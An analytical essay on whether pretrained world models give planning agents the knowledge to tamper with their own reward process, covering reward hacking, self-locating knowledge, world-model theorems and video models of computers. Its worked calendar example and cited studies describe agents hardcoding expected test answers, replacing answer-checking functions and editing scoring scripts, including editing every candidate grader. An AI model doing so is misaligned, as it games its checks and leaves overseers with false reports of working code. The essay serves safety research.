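# Pretrained world models and what they know about an agent's own reward process

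## Planning agents, their reward process and the argument in outline

A planning agent is an AI system that predicts the results of several possible courses of action and takes the one with the best predicted result. Its predictions come from a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what the agent will observe next, given what has happened so far and an action. The idea is much older than current AI. *World Models*, a survey of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), cites an early design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who paired a controller with a second module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

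World models used to learn mostly from the agent's own activity in a game or simulator. Many are now pretrained on large amounts of video, text or code from the internet, some of which describes computers, test scripts and the training of AI systems. An agent may therefore plan with a model that already contains information about the kind of machinery that produces its reward. Does that make the agent more likely to plan to interfere with that machinery instead of doing the task?

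### How the agent chooses an action

The agent starts from an observation, such as a camera image or terminal output. It condenses this and what came before into a *state*, a summary of whatever matters for predicting what comes next. The *planner*, the part of the agent that generates and compares possible futures, then proposes actions to simulate. It draws them from a *proposal distribution*, which gives the probability of proposing each action. No planner can try everything, so an action with a negligible probability in this distribution will probably never be considered.

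For each suggested action the world model predicts the next state. The planner suggests another action from that imagined state, the model predicts again, and this goes on for a fixed number of steps. One such sequence of actions and predicted results is a *rollout*. A *reward predictor*, a learned component that estimates the reward of an imagined state or step, puts a number on each step, and the planner adds the numbers up:

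$$\hat{G}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{k}\,\hat{r}_{t+k}$$

$t$ is the present moment and $k$ counts imagined steps from it, so $k=0$ is the first action in the rollout. The horizon, $H$, is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. $\hat{r}_{t+k}$ is the predicted reward at step $k$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The total, $\hat{G}_t$, is the rollout's score. If the world model allows several results for the same action, the planner averages the score over them. Many planners also add an estimate of the rewards beyond the horizon. The agent then carries out the first action of the best rollout, observes what actually happens, and plans again.

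Everything in that sum is a prediction. The agent receives no reward while it plans, and it can score actions it has never taken. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a safety advantage, because an agent can foresee an unacceptable outcome while planning and avoid it. The same ability would let an agent predict, without ever having tried it, that interfering with its reward would bring more reward.

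Zidan and colleagues stress that a world model need only represent what prediction and control require. MuZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go, predicts rewards, values and moves without reconstructing the board. An agent can therefore predict its reward very well even if its model contains no information about how that reward is computed.

Planning of this kind is now used with text as well as games. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) notes that language models now serve as the policy, the world model or the evaluator in tree search, which explores branching sequences of actions. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used predicted rewards to rank a language agent's possible actions, and the agent's success rate on a set of simulated household tasks rose from about 34 to 56 per cent. In a small case study, they also combined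 language-model proposals, a learned world model and their reward predictor in one tree search.

For programming, *SWE-World* (2026) uses one language model to predict what a command would print. A second model replaces the final test run and outputs success or failure. The components of a coding agent that plans in imagination therefore exist, although the *SWE-World* models serve mainly as a less resource-intensive substitute for a real computing environment.

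### What pretraining changes

In the older arrangement, the agent acts, records its observations, actions and rewards, and fits its world model to those records. It then uses the improved model to act better and collects more records. Models built this way need little data but, as Zidan and colleagues report, generalise poorly beyond it.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The agent's reward is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks in a goal area. A program outside the grid computes this reward, and the agent can't observe anything that reveals the program. A model fitted to the agent's own steps will learn that diamonds in the goal area bring reward, but those steps contain no evidence about the program that computes it.

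In a second version of the grid, two tiles hold the settings of the reward function. Standing on one flips whether rocks count for or against the agent, and standing on the other does the same for diamonds. The agent can now change its own reward function, but a model without other sources of knowledge will predict the flip only after the agent has happened to step onto the tile, or onto something similar enough.

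*Pretraining* means fitting a model to a large, general body of data before it is used for a particular agent or task. A *pretrained world model* gets most of its knowledge from that data. For example, Meta trained its video model V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then needed fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings to turn it into a model that a robot arm could plan with. A language model used as a world model similarly draws on text that people wrote for other purposes. Internet text includes test scripts, manuals for the software that runs them, explanations of how companies train language models, and research papers about agents that tamper with their reward.

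So the agent's own history no longer limits what its world model can predict about reward machinery. Pretraining gives the model an opportunity to learn about that machinery, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given model learned anything usable. A corpus made up largely of street scenes and cooking videos contains much less relevant information than one full of source code.

### Reward process, reward hacking and reward tampering

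The *reward process* is everything that produces an agent's reward, including code, machines, sensors, stored values and people. Textbooks simplify this to a number that the agent receives from the environment. Everitt and colleagues describe the usual core of the process as a program on a nearby computer, a mechanism that feeds the program information about the world, and perhaps a channel through which a user can correct it. They distinguish the observed reward, which is the output of this process, from the intended reward, which would track the task the designers had in mind. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which learns to act so as to collect reward, maximises the observed reward.

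*Reward hacking* is getting a high score without doing the intended task. An agent can do this without changing the reward process, by exploiting a loophole in what the process measures. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to write a program that sorts documents into clusters. The grader, which is whatever scores the agent's output, tests the program on documents the agent can see in advance, so the agent writes the expected cluster numbers into the code instead of implementing clustering.

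*Reward tampering* is getting reward by interfering with the reward process itself. In the example from Quan and colleagues, an agent working on number puzzles has access to the file that checks its answers, and it replaces the checking function with one that always passes. Scoring the program on fresh documents would defeat the clustering trick but would not help against the replaced function, which no longer checks the answer. Leike and colleagues likewise concluded in 2018 that a more accurate reward model helps against loopholes, while preventing tampering requires protecting the software, the hardware and the feedback.

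Researchers define "reward tampering" differently. Quan and colleagues use the term only for changes to the code that computes the reward, and they put altered tests and timeout settings in other categories. Leike and colleagues include changes to any part of the reward process, even the machine register that holds the reward signal. The broader definition suits a planning agent better, because an agent planning to get a passing verdict gains as much from changing the tests that a scoring script reads as from changing the script.

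### A coding agent with three plans

For example, a coding agent might work inside a container, an isolated environment that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The program here is a calendar that gets leap years wrong. The container also holds four tests, each of which checks the weekday the program gives for a particular date, and a scoring script. The script runs the tests and outputs the agent's reward, which is 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise.

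Real training setups look much like this. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models starts from a change that programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub made to fix a reported problem. They separate the repair from the tests that came with it, restore the project to its broken state inside a container, and add an evaluation script whose pass or fail result is the reward. They keep a script only if it fails the broken version and passes the repaired one.

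The agent has three candidate plans:

- **Fix the bug.** It corrects the leap-year rule, and the calendar works for every date.
- **Satisfy the tests.** It writes the four expected weekdays into the program and leaves the rule broken. This is reward hacking through a loophole.
- **Change the scoring script.** It edits the script so that it outputs 1 whatever the tests find. This is reward tampering.

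Invented numbers show how the formula would rank the three plans. Suppose that the reward predictor has learned to predict the script's output, that the reward arrives once, with the last action, and that $\gamma$ is 0.98. The repair takes ten actions and the world model gives it a 70 per cent chance of passing, so it scores $0.98^{9} \times 0.7$, or about 0.58. Writing in the four answers takes four actions and has a 95 per cent chance of passing, so it scores 0.89. Editing the script takes two actions and has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding, so it scores 0.97. The formula treats a reward for a working calendar the same as a reward for an edited script, and the discount favours shorter plans. If the reward predictor judged the state of the calendar instead, the repair would score highest.

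In 2018 Leike and colleagues called the known examples of tampering somewhat contrived. Their own example was a trick in the game Super Mario World that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game and so, in theory, raise the score. Coding agents have since provided ordinary examples. When the Qwen team had an automated reviewer go through attempts by their model Qwen-Turbo, it found overfitting to visible tests in 30 per cent of them, tampering with the evaluation harness (the code that runs the tests) in about 8 per cent, and tampering with what the tests check against in about 4 per cent. However, Qwen-Turbo was acting in real containers, not searching through imagined ones, so the counts show that agents overfit and tamper, but not that a world model's knowledge led them to do so.

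### The argument in five steps

Concern about tampering does not depend on pretraining. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes. If its designers send a large reward whenever something good happens, the agent may conclude that the good thing is the goal, or it may conclude that the sending of the reward is. No observation can refute the latter, and an agent that accepts it has a reason to take over the sending. Their agent is an abstraction, and the abstraction leaves open how a real system would come to have a workable idea of the apparatus. Pretraining is one possible answer. Spelled out for a planning agent, the argument runs:

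1. The world model represents reward processes: it contains something about graders, scoring code and the way they produce rewards.
2. The model links one such process to this agent: it represents a particular script, machine or person as the thing that is scoring the agent now.
3. Because of this, the planner's search generates rollouts in which the agent tampers with that process.
4. Those rollouts score higher than the honest ones.
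5. The plan would work if the agent carried it out.

Each of these claims can fail while the others hold. The calendar agent's model might predict terminal output quite accurately but contain nothing about scripts that turn test results into rewards. Or it might represent such scripts in general but treat the one in this container as an ordinary file. The link in step 2 also has to pick out the right object, because a container can hold several things that look like graders. For example, the audit for *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, found that an agent had taken measurements during development with an edited copy of a checker. The audit treated this as a borderline case and did not count it as an exploit.

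The search can also miss a plan whose outcome the world model could have predicted. If earlier training has made the agent very unlikely to suggest editing the scoring script, a planner that tries a few dozen rollouts may never include one that does. Conversely, a planner that tries edits more or less at random might change the script without any knowledge of graders, in which case tampering rollouts appear without the first two steps. To show that the world model's knowledge is responsible for tampering, one has to compare searches with and without that knowledge.

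Step 4 depends on the reward predictor and how the planner uses it. Everitt and colleagues describe designs that remove even a very capable agent's incentive to change the reward function.

The last step is whether the plan works outside the model. If the real grader runs from a clean copy that the agent cannot reach, editing the script in the container does not change the real score, and the plan's high predicted score was only an error in the world model. Choosing a plan because of such an error is usually called *model exploitation*. Some evidence suggests that real tampering often doesn't help. In the Qwen team's hardened containers, attempts that involved tampering with the harness passed 41 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for all attempts. This is a correlation, and agents may tamper more on problems they cannot solve.

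The first four steps can still do harm if this last one fails. The planner acts on the predicted score, so an agent with a mistaken model would still make the edit, and the *OWE-Bench* auditors count an exploit attempt even when something blocks it.

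## What it means for a world model to know about a reward process

The claim that a world model "knows about" its agent's reward can mean at least four things. The calendar agent, whose reward comes from a script that runs four tests, might plan with a model that contains:

- *Generic knowledge*: information about how computers, graders or training work in general. For instance, the model represents that developers often score coding agents with scripts that run tests.
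- *Specific knowledge*: information about one particular grader's code, location or settings. The model may have met this very script in its training data, and can predict its text and the folder that holds it.
- *Self-locating knowledge*: information that one particular reward process is the one scoring this agent now.
- *Action-conditional knowledge*: the ability to predict how a grader's reward would change if an agent did a given thing. The model predicts, for example, that after a certain edit the script will output 1 even if every test fails.

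Symbols make it clearer how these fit together. Call the grader $G$, the reward it outputs $R_G$, and the reward of this agent $r$. Action-conditional knowledge of $G$ consists of correct values for

$$P(R_G \mid \mathrm{do}(a))$$

for a range of actions $a$, including actions on $G$ itself. The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use for interventions, means that someone makes $a$ happen instead of merely observing that it did. Self-locating knowledge is the equation $r = R_G$. Together they give $P(r \mid \mathrm{do}(a))$, which the planner needs in order to score an imagined edit.

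If the equation is missing, the planner may still happen to produce a rollout that contains the edit, but the edit will not raise the rollout's score. If the action-conditional predictions are missing, the model may identify the right script and still predict no gain from changing it. Generic and specific knowledge help mainly by supporting these predictions. For example, a model with extensive information about scripts can predict what an edit would do to one it has never observed running. Such knowledge isn't strictly necessary. In the grid world of Everitt and colleagues, an agent that has stepped on the right tile can learn that doing so flips its reward, although its model contains no information about graders.

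An agent whose records contain only its own rewards doesn't need a separate step to work out which reward process applies to it (self-location). A pretrained model learns mostly about rewards that went to other agents, so it needs some other way to identify its own reward process.

### Which grader is mine?

Philosophers have studied this kind of gap for decades. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized he was that shopper. He had believed all along that someone was making a mess, but only the belief that *he* was making it led him to stop and rearrange the sack in his cart.

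*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to language models. In the paper's analogy, Brad Pitt wakes with amnesia and reads that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine, but he does not look for the medicine until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a language model could contain accurate information about how models of its type get high scores on a safety test without using it in its own answers.

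Knowing more facts about the world may not help a model work out which agent it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) recounts David Lewis's example of two gods who know every fact about their world, except that neither knows which of the two he is. Similarly, a model with a complete description of two identical containers, each with its own agent and scoring script, could be unable to tell which agent and script are its own.

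A model can answer questions about reward processes fluently without knowing which process rewards it. *Scheming AIs* (2023) notes that training leads models to describe themselves correctly as, say, GPT-4 from OpenAI, but that this may be a memorised response to a certain kind of question rather than information built into the world model. A model that explains reinforcement learning perfectly but cannot tell which of two scripts in its container scores it has generic knowledge. It may also predict correctly how an edit to either script would change that script's output.

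This would not necessarily stop the agent from tampering. With the invented numbers from the calendar example, editing the right script scored 0.97 and repairing the calendar scored 0.58. Suppose the model gives each of two scripts an even chance of being the real one, and editing the wrong one earns nothing. Editing one script then scores about 0.49, which is less than the repair, but editing both takes four actions and scores 0.93. Self-location can therefore be partial and still lead to tampering, because a short list of candidate scripts can be enough if the agent can reach them all.

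A world model can know about an agent's own reward process without representing a self. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, doubt that beliefs about oneself are needed to explain action. For example, two friends may both believe that Mike's trousers are on fire and both want Mike to roll on the ground, but only Mike has the ability to make Mike roll. The encyclopedia entry questions whether this explanation works for all human action. It fits a planner fairly well, because the actions a planner proposes and the reward it predicts are its own whether or not the model represents a self. The predicted reward only has to depend on the script that computes the agent's reward.

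### Depicting a computer and modelling how it works

A video model that can generate an office with a computer on the desk and code on the screen represents what offices look like. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) sets a higher standard: a useful world model predicts how the environment changes under intervention and which hidden variables matter for control. For the computer, those variables would include the contents of its files and whether a program is running while the monitor is off. If someone in the scene deletes a file and later lists the folder, a model that meets this standard shows the folder without the file, while a model that only depicts computers shows a plausible list that may still include it.

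A world model that represents only how a computer looks may be enough for some tasks. A robot that must avoid knocking the computer over, for example, does not need to model its file system. But such a model is useless for planning to change a score on the computer. Even a model of how the computer works would not be enough unless it also represented how the computer is connected to the agent's reward.

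A language model can also depict a result without modelling the process that produces it. Logs of test runs usually end with a line reporting how many tests passed, and a model could learn to produce such a line without tracking whether the program works.

A model can predict real logs accurately whether it bases its reward predictions on the state of the calendar or on the script's output, because a correct calendar and a passing verdict occur together in ordinary runs of the calendar task. Richens and Everitt would call such a prediction associative, meaning that it is about which things occur together. The two kinds of model disagree only under an intervention. If the agent edits the script and leaves the calendar broken, a model that relies on the calendar predicts a reward of 0, while one that relies on the script's output predicts a reward of 1. Cohen and colleagues analyze a similar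 ambiguity about the goal, in which the rival hypotheses also agree on the agent's past observations.

### Stored knowledge and knowledge that shapes rollouts

A fact can be stored in a model's weights without affecting what the model does. Berglund and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then asked it to reply as Pangolin, without mentioning German in the prompt or leaving room for step-by-step reasoning. When the training data repeated each description verbatim, accuracy was about zero. When they paraphrased each description in 300 ways, the model could act on the descriptions, and larger models did so more often. GPT-3 is an old model, and a planner that writes out its reasoning would connect two facts more easily. But the experiment shows why a correct answer about graders is weak evidence that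 a planner's rollouts take graders into account.

A model might correctly predict what editing a file does without representing that the file sets its agent's reward. Its rollouts show the new text in the file, and may even show the script printing 1, but the predicted reward stays the same, so the model predicts no advantage from the edit. An agent with this model might still edit the file for another reason, such as tidying up the code, and change its own reward without predicting it.

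The same rollouts would come from a model in which the connection is stored but the reward predictor ignores it, for example because it judges only the state of the calendar. To tell these cases apart, one needs more than one kind of test:

| Test | What success establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model about its grader | It can produce true statements about the grader | Whether it has memorised a reply, and whether its rollouts depend on the information |
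| Train a probe, a small model that reads a property such as "this file is the grader" off the internal activations | The activations carry information about the property | Whether the model uses it, and how much of the work the probe does |
| Alter those activations and watch the predictions | The predictions depend on the information | Whether the predictions are correct |
| Compare predicted next states with real ones | The model predicts the grader's ordinary behaviour | What it predicts when the agent interferes |
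| Change only the imagined action, from repairing the calendar to editing the script | The predicted reward responds to tampering | Whether the planner would ever propose the edit |

Testing for self-locating knowledge requires a variant of the last test. The experimenter puts two scripts in the container and varies only the evidence about which one scores the agent. If the model has self-locating knowledge, the gain it predicts from editing should move from one script to the other as that evidence changes.

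### The theorem that general agents contain world models

An agent may also have to learn certain things about its environment just to be good at its tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, even if nobody built one into it. A planning agent has a world model by design, so the question here is what that model has to cover.

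In the theorem, the environment is a set of states and actions, and each action in a given state leads to a particular next state with some probability $p$. There are finitely many states and at least two actions, the probabilities do not change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the state fully and always makes the same choice in the same situation. It receives goals, and the environment has no reward function. Each goal is either a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching a certain state next or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. The number $n$ is the *depth* of the goal.

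The agent need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. Then anyone who can observe its choices under different goals can compute an estimate $\hat{p}$ of each probability $p$, and the error is limited by

$$|\hat{p}-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

The method offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a command works 70 per cent of the time, and the agent must commit at the start to one of two goals, either that the command works at most $r$ times in ten runs or that it works more than $r$ times. When $r$ is 6, "more than $r$" is more likely, and when $r$ is 7, "at most $r$" is more likely. A perfect agent switches goals between these values, which shows that the probability is around 0.7, while an imperfect agent switches less precisely.

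For a command that works 90 per cent of the time and an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent, the error bound is 0.14 at depth 11 and about 0.045 at depth 101. Agents that handle longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models. Rare events are an exception. If an edit gets past a file's protection once in a thousand attempts, the bound at depth 101 is 0.0047, nearly five times the edit's probability of success, so the agent can meet the theorem's standard with a poor estimate of that probability.

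Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent must reach every goal immediately after its first action, we can infer nothing about the probabilities from its choices, even if it is optimal. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that is.

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but the agent may not plan with it. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* makes the same objection to the earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt. One can work out a utility function from a consistent gambler's bets, but this does not show that the gambler stores one and consults it.

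### Does competence require a model of the grader?

Whether an agent's world model covers its reward process depends on the agent's goals. The theorem covers the scoring script only if the state description includes the script's contents and output. Even then, the proof recovers each probability from the agent's choices on goals whose success depends on that probability. If an agent is reliable only on goals about calendars, its choices may contain no information about what happens when someone edits the script.

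In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for individual transitions and note that an agent often succeeds despite having a completely wrong model of dynamics irrelevant to its goals. In a maze with 625 states, their agent planned near-optimal routes to a key and a door placed where its model was accurate, but often got stuck in loops when seeking a pen and paper placed where the model was inaccurate. Such failures don't prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge, because the planning may be at fault instead.

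Some software work includes goals about graders. Programmers ask coding agents to repair test runners, to make a script report skipped tests, and to find out why a check passes when it should fail. An agent that does these tasks reliably must have action-conditional knowledge about such scripts. But these scripts belong to the user's project and do not score the agent, so the work does not require self-locating knowledge.

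If the agent's goal is the reward itself, the plan most likely to pass in the calendar example is editing the script. Compared with that plan, an agent that always repairs the program has a failure rate of 29 per cent, and one that always writes in the expected answers has a rate of only 4 per cent. An agent that wants a high reward therefore doesn't have to learn how to edit its grader if another method works nearly as well. The pressure to learn this is strongest on tasks the agent cannot pass any other way.

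Many graders are also hidden from the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. The extension relies on goals about the underlying state. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. So an agent whose goal is to see a passing verdict may not need a model of the hidden program that issues it.

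The theorem by Richens and Everitt could give a stronger reason to expect a model of the grader, but its assumptions limit how far it applies here. They prove that an agent which adapts well to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned the causes of everything upstream of its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. If the utility is the script's output, the script is upstream. But the proof assumes that the agent's decision affects nothing upstream of the utility, which rules out tampering. It also requires the agent to adapt to changes in those upstream causes, which here would include changes to the script.

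An agent would need self-location if it worked in many containers with different graders and had to behave differently in each. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that must succeed across a family of environments without being told which one they are in. Anything such an agent learns about its current environment has to be in its memory of past observations. By the same reasoning, an agent that must satisfy a strict grader in one container and a lenient one in another has to remember some evidence of which grader it faces, unless the same behaviour satisfies both.

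All these results concern the minimum a competent agent must know, and pretraining can supply more. The results exempt short-sighted agents, but those agents' models can still be informative, because a planner that looks only one step ahead can use the same pretrained model as one that looks a hundred steps ahead.

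## What models trained on video represent of computers

A video of someone using a computer shows the screen and perhaps the person's hands, but not the files or the running programs. A model trained on such video can learn about files and programs only from their effects on the picture.

### How a video world model predicts the next frame

A video world model predicts each frame from the earlier frames and the user's actions. Rivard, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralOS*, write the probability of a whole video as a product of such predictions:

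$$P(x_{1:T}\mid a_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, a_{\le t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the frame at step $t$, $x_{<t}$ are the frames before it, and $a_{\le t}$ are the actions so far, such as mouse movements and key presses. The model generates a frame, adds it to the history and generates the next one, so an early mistake can spoil all the later frames.

Each new frame starts as random noise. During training, the developers mix a real frame with noise,

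$$\tilde{x}_t = (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau\,x_t$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $\tau$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the frame survives. The network receives this mixture together with the history and the actions, and learns to recover the clean frame. To generate a frame it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in several passes. Most current systems do this on a compressed version of the frame, which is cheaper.

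The training objective measures only errors in the picture. If nobody opens a file during a clip and the file doesn't affect the screen, the model can leave it out without increasing its loss.

Most internet video also lacks a record of what the user pressed, but a model may need few such records. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a model on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, with mouse and keyboard records for only 100 of those hours. On two measures of picture accuracy, the model achieved 85 and 100 per cent of the improvement that the full set of records would have brought. In another test, they withheld all the action records for two of the game's three dimensions, which look very different from the third. The model still achieved 76 and 80 per cent of the improvement there. If the same holds for computers, a model could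 learn a good deal from screen recordings alone and need only a few labelled hours to connect what it learned to a keyboard.

### The Genie models

The best-known video world models are those in Google DeepMind's Genie series. A user describes a world in words or supplies an image, and the model generates the world frame by frame as the user moves through it. Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2 as a source of endlessly varied worlds for training and testing agents. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, Genie 2 could run for up to 60 seconds but often went wrong much earlier, while 2025's Genie 3 ran for several minutes before visible errors appeared. Genie 3 users could also change the world with a text prompt while they were in it.

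Genie 3 has no fixed 3D scene. According to Google's *Project Genie*, it generates the path ahead as the user moves. An object that goes out of view therefore persists only through the model's memory of earlier frames. Hafner and colleagues could not compare their model with Genie 3 because Genie 3 accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button. An agent with those controls cannot type a command, so it could not use Genie 3 to imagine editing a script, whatever the model had learned about scripts.

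*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next version on 27 October 2026, with sound, better physics and more natural human movement. Google first gave it to selected testers and then, as *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) reported on 18 November, to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, continuous interaction lasts "a few minutes", visual details and objects can shift or drift, more noticeably the longer a simulation runs, and legible text often appears only if the user's description of the world includes it. These are serious limits for simulating a computer, since a terminal consists of text and a file has to stay the same while nobody is looking at it.

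Google's Gemini models, which can read and write text, help to run Genie 4's worlds, so part of what happens in them comes from a language model. One of them, Gemini Omni, keeps the simulation close to real-world appearance and behaviour. Others interpret the user's prompts, plan events as the world changes and help to keep it coherent. In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while Genie 4 generates the frames.

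### Simulated desktops and terminals

Other researchers have trained video models directly on computer screens. NeuralOS simulates a Linux desktop with four applications. At each step, a recurrent network updates a summary of the computer's state, including things like open programs and hidden windows, and a second network draws the screen from that summary. Rivard and colleagues trained it on about 122,000 half-minute sessions, nearly all of them random clicking, mouse movement and typing. NeuralOS places the cursor accurately and opens folders and applications when the user clicks them. It is much worse at fine-grained keyboard input, which is what a coding agent would mostly use.

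One early problem illustrates the difference between association and intervention. When the training data consisted only of sessions by an AI agent using the desktop, the model learned to predict that a window would close when the cursor moved towards its close button, even without a click. This happened because the movement and the click nearly always occurred together in those sessions. Adding random sessions, in which the movement often occurred without the click, reduced the problem. Recordings of programmers are likely to have a similar gap, with many examples of people repairing code and then passing the tests, and few of people rewriting the tests to get a pass.

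Rivard and colleagues also taught NeuralOS to simulate opening, playing and closing the video game Doom on this desktop, where Doom had never been installed. They trained it on synthetic desktop clips combined with recordings of the game. The model can thus convincingly simulate a program from pictures of it even if the program isn't on the machine, so a convincing picture of a scoring script at work would likewise be weak evidence about the script.

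Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Computers*, worked on terminals as well as desktops. They started with Wan2.1, a general video generator, and trained it on about 1,100 hours of publicly shared terminal recordings. They cut these into some 824,000 clips of about five seconds and had a language model write a caption for each. The video model generates the rest of a clip from its caption and first frame. They trained a second version on about 128,000 scripted recordings, which are cleaner and make exact measurement easier.

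The result looks like a terminal that scrolls, wraps long lines and keeps its colours. On the scripted recordings, 54 per cent of characters were correct after the extra training, up from 3 per cent before it, and 31 per cent of lines were exactly right. Before the extra training, Wan2.1 had already learned from general video, but it drew garbled text when asked for a terminal. This is only one model, and a model may fail to draw letters for reasons unrelated to what it has learned about terminals, but the result doesn't support the idea that general video teaches a model how terminals work.

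Much of the content on the screen also came from the captions. Captions that transcribed the text and colours gave noticeably more accurate frames than captions that summarised the session. Zhuge and colleagues tested the models only on recorded prompts and actions, whereas a planning agent would have to use the simulated computer live.

### What the rise from 4 to 83 per cent shows

Zhuge and colleagues tested whether the terminal model could calculate by giving it 100 basic arithmetic problems as terminal sessions, in which it had to draw the right answer. It got 4 per cent right. Wan2.1 scored 0 per cent, Google's video generator Veo 3.1 scored 2 per cent and OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 71 per cent.

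They then rewrote the prompts without changing the model, and its score rose to 83 per cent. Zhuge and colleagues take this as evidence that the text prompt can steer the model and that the model draws the symbols it is given fairly reliably, not that it does arithmetic. About half of the captions for the arithmetic clips in training had stated the correct answer, so the model had been trained to draw answers it was given. A rewritten prompt can also contain strong hints, or even a result that a separate language model worked out.

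The same doubt applies to Sora 2, whose high score doesn't show which part of the system computed the answer. The score may come from a better video model or from extra training, but Zhuge and colleagues also suggest that a language model may rewrite the user's prompt and compute the answer before the video model starts.

Suppose the calendar agent used such a model to plan and to simulate the four tests. If the caption described all four tests passing, the model would probably show four passes whether or not the leap-year rule was correct, so its prediction would be only as accurate as the caption. A language model that had read the code carefully might write an accurate caption. The combined system would then predict the reward correctly, but the video model would only have drawn the result the caption described.

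### From a drawn terminal to a running scoring script

These models are still far from simulating a scoring script. To predict the script's output without help from a caption, a model has to work out what the calendar program prints for each of the four dates, compare that with the expected weekdays, and draw the resulting verdict on the screen. A model that gets only 4 out of 100 sums right has little chance of doing this except by guessing.

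The model also has to remember what is in the script while the script is off the screen. Training on five-second clips is poor preparation for this. When a programmer edits a file and runs it a minute later, the edit and its effect end up in different clips, so the model can't learn to connect them. NeuralOS's running summary is better suited to remembering such things, but it helps only if the training data show which hidden details matter later.

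A third difficulty is precision. In the calendar example, the reward depends on whether the script prints 1 or 0, which differ by a few pixels. Zhuge and colleagues found that scores on common measures of picture quality can stay high even when small text is visibly blurred, because most of a terminal is background. A model can therefore score well on these measures and still be unable to predict the character that decides the reward.

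However, the plan to edit the script may be the easiest of the three to simulate. Simulating the repair requires the model to predict whether four calculations come out right, while simulating a script edited to always print 1 only requires it to keep track of the edit and draw a 1. A weak world model could therefore predict the results of tampering more accurately than those of honest work. A planner that penalises uncertain predictions could then favour tampering, provided the model also predicts that the printed 1 brings the agent a reward. None of these experiments tested this.

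### Where the reward comes from

When an agent trains inside a generated world, its reward usually comes from outside that world. SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025) is a Google DeepMind agent, built on a Gemini model, that acts in 3D games with a keyboard and mouse. One Gemini model sets a task, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and SIMA 2 attempts it. Another Gemini model rates a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its rated attempts. The team adjusted the rating instructions until the ratings agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos.

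The team ran this process in city scenes generated by Genie 3. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most test tasks, which were set in natural landscapes the agent had not trained in. The ratings served as both the reward and the measure of progress, so a trick that raised the rating without accomplishing the task would also have looked like progress. The team had a more independent check in the Viking game ASKA, where a person gave the improved agent instructions for an hour. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter.

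Genie 3 only generated the scenes. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* quotes Google as saying that the model "is not aware of the agent's goal" and simulates the future from the agent's actions. Nothing in the candy store corresponds to the Gemini model that does the rating or is connected to it, so SIMA 2 can't tamper with that model from inside the store. It might still find a loophole, for instance by turning the camera towards something that resembles a lollipop.

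SIMA 2 uses Genie 3 as a place to practise. Dreamer 4, the agent that Hafner and colleagues built, comes closer to planning in imagination, because it learns from rollouts of its own world model. They trained it in three stages:

1. They trained the world model to predict Minecraft video, using the recorded actions.
2. They added two small networks, one that predicts what a player would do next and one that predicts the reward for a given task. The rewards came from event records in the data, such as a note that the player had picked up a diamond.
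3. They let the agent practise in rollouts, with the reward predictor scoring each one. The main network stayed fixed, and only the policy and a network that estimates later rewards continued to learn.

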